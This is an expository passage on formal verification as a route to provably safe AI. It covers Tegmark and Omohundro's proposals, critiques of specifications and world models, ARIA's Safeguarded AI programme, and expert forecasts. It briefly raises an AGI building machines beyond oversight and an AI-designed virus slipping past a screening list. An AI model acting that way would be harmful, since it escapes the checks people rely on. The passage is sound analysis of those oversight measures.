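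All providers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to take part, and the hardware would have to resist attacks by people who can open it up. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that erase a device's secret keys when someone tampers with it. They list proving that such sensors detect every physically possible attack as an open problem.

### Turning a network into a program

Interpretability has an unusual role in this plan because Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look far too messy to verify. They think networks are better than ordinary programs at learning, because gradient descent can improve a network's weights a little at a time, while a search through all possible programs has no such guide. But once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code should be able to run it just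 as efficiently.

They suggest two ways to get that code. An AI system could write down what it knows as a program, much as physicists can write down the law of gravity without understanding their own brains. This may require an AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI with access to the first one's weights could use mechanistic interpretability to extract the algorithm.

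For the network g(x) = ReLU(1.02x) + ReLU(−0.97x), the extracted program would return |x|. For inputs between −1 and 1, the program's output never exceeds 1, while the network's output reaches 1.02. Because an extracted program replaces the network, it only has to meet the specification and be good enough at the task. The structureless error is then no longer a gap in the proof, but leaving it out may make the program less capable than the network.

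This loss need not occur on a small task. ARC's hand-built network, for example, was more accurate than the trained network that gave ARC the idea. The loss has been severe for language models, judging by Bushnaq's estimate for autoencoders.

No one knows whether a program with a language model's abilities could be much simpler than the model. Converting a network into ordinary code does not make it easier to verify if the code still multiplies and adds 500 billion stored constants. Tegmark and Omohundro propose testing extraction on networks trained to imitate a known program, such as a sorting routine. Success would show that the tools can recover a short algorithm when one exists.

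Their forecast for proofs has held up better than their hopes for extracting a language model's abilities into verified code. In 2023, when the best systems could prove about 83 percent of the theorems in a Metamath collection, they expected AI to verify software soon. Within about three years, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had verified widely used programs. Tegmark says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that his own team also aims to verify Signal. Extraction has had no comparable success.

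### A model of the world, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also joined David Dalrymple and others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

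Consider a delivery drone that must not hit anything. The world model might state that obstacles stand still, that the drone flies at v = 10 metres per second, that it reacts within t = 0.1 seconds, and that its brakes slow it by a = 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is then

v²/(2a) + vt = 10 + 1 = 11 metres

If the software always starts to react while an obstacle is still at least 11 metres away, the verifier can prove that the drone never hits one.

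The proof doesn't depend on how the drone chooses its route. A neural network could choose it, and a small verified program could override the network whenever an obstacle comes too close. People would have to understand the world model and the specification, because the proof assumes both are correct, but they wouldn't have to understand the network's weights. If the world model were also a trained network, interpretability could help people turn it into equations they can inspect.

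### Whether a proof can cover the physical world

The main objections concern these two inputs. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that harm in the physical world is very hard to specify. "The drone touches no obstacle" is precise, but a drone that meets this specification can still drop its parcel on someone.

Safety is even harder to prove in biology. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares requiring DNA synthesisers to have proof that a sequence is safe for people to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't even know what much of the genetic material already in the human body does. A machine could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known dangers, but this much weaker guarantee would not stop a new virus that an AI system had designed to look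 unlike anything on the list.

Even within software, harm to others is difficult to define. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's post pointed out that a proof can show that a program resists attack, but that it is much harder to prove the program poses no threat to anything else. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact.

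In that discussion, Omohundro replied by narrowing the goal to protecting infrastructure from AI, by proving that software has no security holes, that hardware doesn't leak secrets and that nobody can break the encryption. An untrusted AI could still design a device or propose an action if it supplied a proof that a trusted system could check. This is more realistic than the 2023 plan, in which every deployed AGI would itself consist of proof-carrying code.

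The narrower goal would not stop an AGI from building its own machines somewhere out of reach. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. One possible answer is a network of sensors that provably report only a forbidden activity, so countries might accept them on their territory. Omohundro admitted to not yet understanding how this would work out.

Dickson's second objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so any world model will leave things out. Omohundro answered that physicists have complete laws for everyday conditions, namely the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Engineers have formal models of materials, fluids and circuits, and some scientists are now writing such models in Lean.

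Nobody can use the laws of physics to calculate how a drone or a human body will behave, even though the laws may well be complete enough. Engineers instead use approximations specific to each problem, fill the gaps with measurements, and add large safety margins for what they can't model. Other participants disagreed about how well physicists understand the steps between the basic laws and these approximations. One who defended Omohundro on the physics was still inclined to side with the critics on formal verification.

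A proof inherits any mistake in the specification or the model, which is the third objection. If ice on the propellers halves the drone's braking, it needs 21 metres to stop instead of 11, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it describes a drone without ice. The same problem limits guarantees that come as probabilities. If p is the proved limit on the chance of harm according to the model, and q is the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, then

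chance of harm ≤ p + q

If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the limit is about one in a hundred. A better model could lower that limit much more than a better proof could.

Omohundro proposes designing systems so that people can prove things about them. This answers the undecidability theorems well, but it helps less when the model is wrong. The drone's designers could allow for ice by requiring 21 metres, but they would still have to think of the ice, and the drone would be useless in narrow streets.

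Dickson also points out that proofs that drones can't crash or cause harm would be worth a lot of money even without any worry about AI, so if they were remotely practical, people should be able to name several. Omohundro accepts that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of big challenges, but argues that past practice is a poor guide because both the threats and the tools are changing quickly. In 2024 Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and it has come true. That progress removes the difficulty of finding proofs, which was one reason formal methods were rare, but it doesn't provide the missing models.

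### Why most systems have no specification

Specifications are often missing even when no physics is involved. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds (2025) imagines aliens who will spare humanity if it produces a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. This would be extremely expensive but possible, since researchers have already verified a smaller compiler. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser, humanity would be in trouble, because nobody can state exactly what a web browser is supposed to do. Galois works on formal verification, so Dodds has no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

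According to Dodds, the most useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They also tend to describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users usually agree that the system should meet them, and they usually don't change much when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, file parsers and operating-system kernels have specifications like this, and these systems are also the best-known successes of verification. Dodds thinks they are a tiny and unrepresentative group.

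Most other systems have too many informal specifications instead of a single formal one. A browser's specifications might include design documents, manuals, slides, tests and stories about what users want. For an old system, the only full specification may be whatever it currently does.

The specification in the zlib theorem has all five features. Robustness to small changes in an image's pixels is also simple and has a clear boundary, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by a safe image classifier. The rule "never help with an attack" has none of the five. Its boundary is especially unclear because the same chemistry answer can help a student or a poisoner, depending on facts outside the conversation.

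Dodds suggests that with a good specification, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". The results from autumn 2026 fit this idea. AI greatly reduced the expense, and the successes came in file parsers, compression and encryption, where people already had a specification or could derive one from existing tests. Tegmark and Omohundro are more optimistic about specifications, and consider it quite easy, for instance, to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so even this specification leaves out part of what an owner wants.

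### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme's first thesis, published in early 2024, proposed using advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that would allow only what it could verify.

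Ammann wrote the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026 and gave two reasons for changing course. AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models into software tools for formal modelling and proof. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme, which will end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient.

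The tools are meant for large teams of AI agents. One goal is a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a proof, so that agents can build on each other's work without rechecking it. Another is a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. A typical specification might limit how much an AI controller raises the probability of a blackout, compared with doing nothing.

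Ammann accepts that a direct proof about a neural network that controls a power grid may be infeasible. The programme's alternative is a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches its target. For the rotating point on which interval arithmetic failed, the squared distance from the origin is such a function. Rotation leaves it unchanged, and moving the point 15 percent closer multiplies it by 0.85², or about 0.72, so one line of algebra proves that the point approaches the origin.

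For complicated systems, a second neural network can learn the certificate, and a verifier then checks that its value falls at every step. Nobody has to explain how either network works, so the approach depends less on interpretability than Tegmark and Omohundro's plan does. The check still becomes harder as the networks grow.

As AI takes over the search for proofs, the remaining risk lies mostly in the specifications and assumptions. ARIA therefore funds tools to help people write and audit them, for example by finding cases where a specification permits something its author didn't intend. It also funds work on who should decide what level of risk is acceptable, and on how a regulator could confirm that a proof applies to the system in use.

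The first applications are in cybersecurity, where good specifications are most common. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one project, Keystone, in which researchers at Imperial College London, EPFL and elsewhere are building a verified version of the software that serves language models to users. They are concerned about attacks that shut down a service and failures that mix up the data of customers who share a graphics chip. ARIA states in its call for such projects that gaining speed from AI does not require trusting it.

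### What surveys and forecasts add

Experts disagree about which of these directions deserve funding. For its *Expert Survey* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked 53 specialists from universities, companies and civil society to rate research areas in AI reliability and security. Each person rated some of the 105 areas for importance and tractability, meaning how likely work on the area is to make progress. Opinions differed most on architectures designed to be verifiable and on the analysis of circuits. That fits the later public argument over how much can be learned from readable neurons.

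Because each expert rated only part of the list, the number of ratings for one area can be far below 53. If ten people rate an area from 1 to 5 and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the average is about plus or minus 0.7, which is enough to move the area far up or down a ranking. Disagreement is even harder to measure, because with ten ratings an observed standard deviation of 1 is compatible with a true value from about 0.7 to 1.8. Among 105 areas, a few will look unusually divisive by chance.

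The survey's most positive result is that 52 of the 53 experts rated at least one area as both important and tractable. These experts could still be pessimistic about most of the areas. If someone rates 20 areas and has only a one-in-five chance of scoring each one highly on both counts, the chance of at least one such area is 99 percent. People who agree to take part in such a survey may also be more hopeful about the research than those who don't.

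A funder can still use a survey like this to find where informed people disagree, and so where a decisive experiment would be most useful, but not to learn whether verifiable architectures will work. This survey also predates the large AI-written proofs of 2026, which may have changed some experts' minds about tractability.

Forecasts about specific achievements are easier to check. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made several forecasts about verified software for the end of 2027, each with a probability above 80 percent. The results on the 123 libraries and on Signal, about four months later, give them some support. Another test of what is possible is *High Voltage*, a project by Galois and the company Math, Inc. that the research organisation RAND conceived and funded. It will attempt to verify the part of the WireGuard networking software that sets up an encrypted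 connection, about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. At the seL4 team's rate, this would take nearly three person-years.

One person's forecasts are weak evidence until the deadline passes, and even then a handful of outcomes is little to judge the forecaster's accuracy by. If five independent events each have an 80 percent chance, all five happen only about a third of the time, so one or two misses would not discredit the forecasts. Forecasts about verified software are also not independent, since faster AI progress would make all of them more likely to come true.

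Irving cautioned that an AI agent that misunderstands what its user wants can make the same mistake in the program and in the specification it writes, and the proof will then succeed despite the mistake. Having a different AI system write the specification would help only if that system didn't share the misunderstanding.
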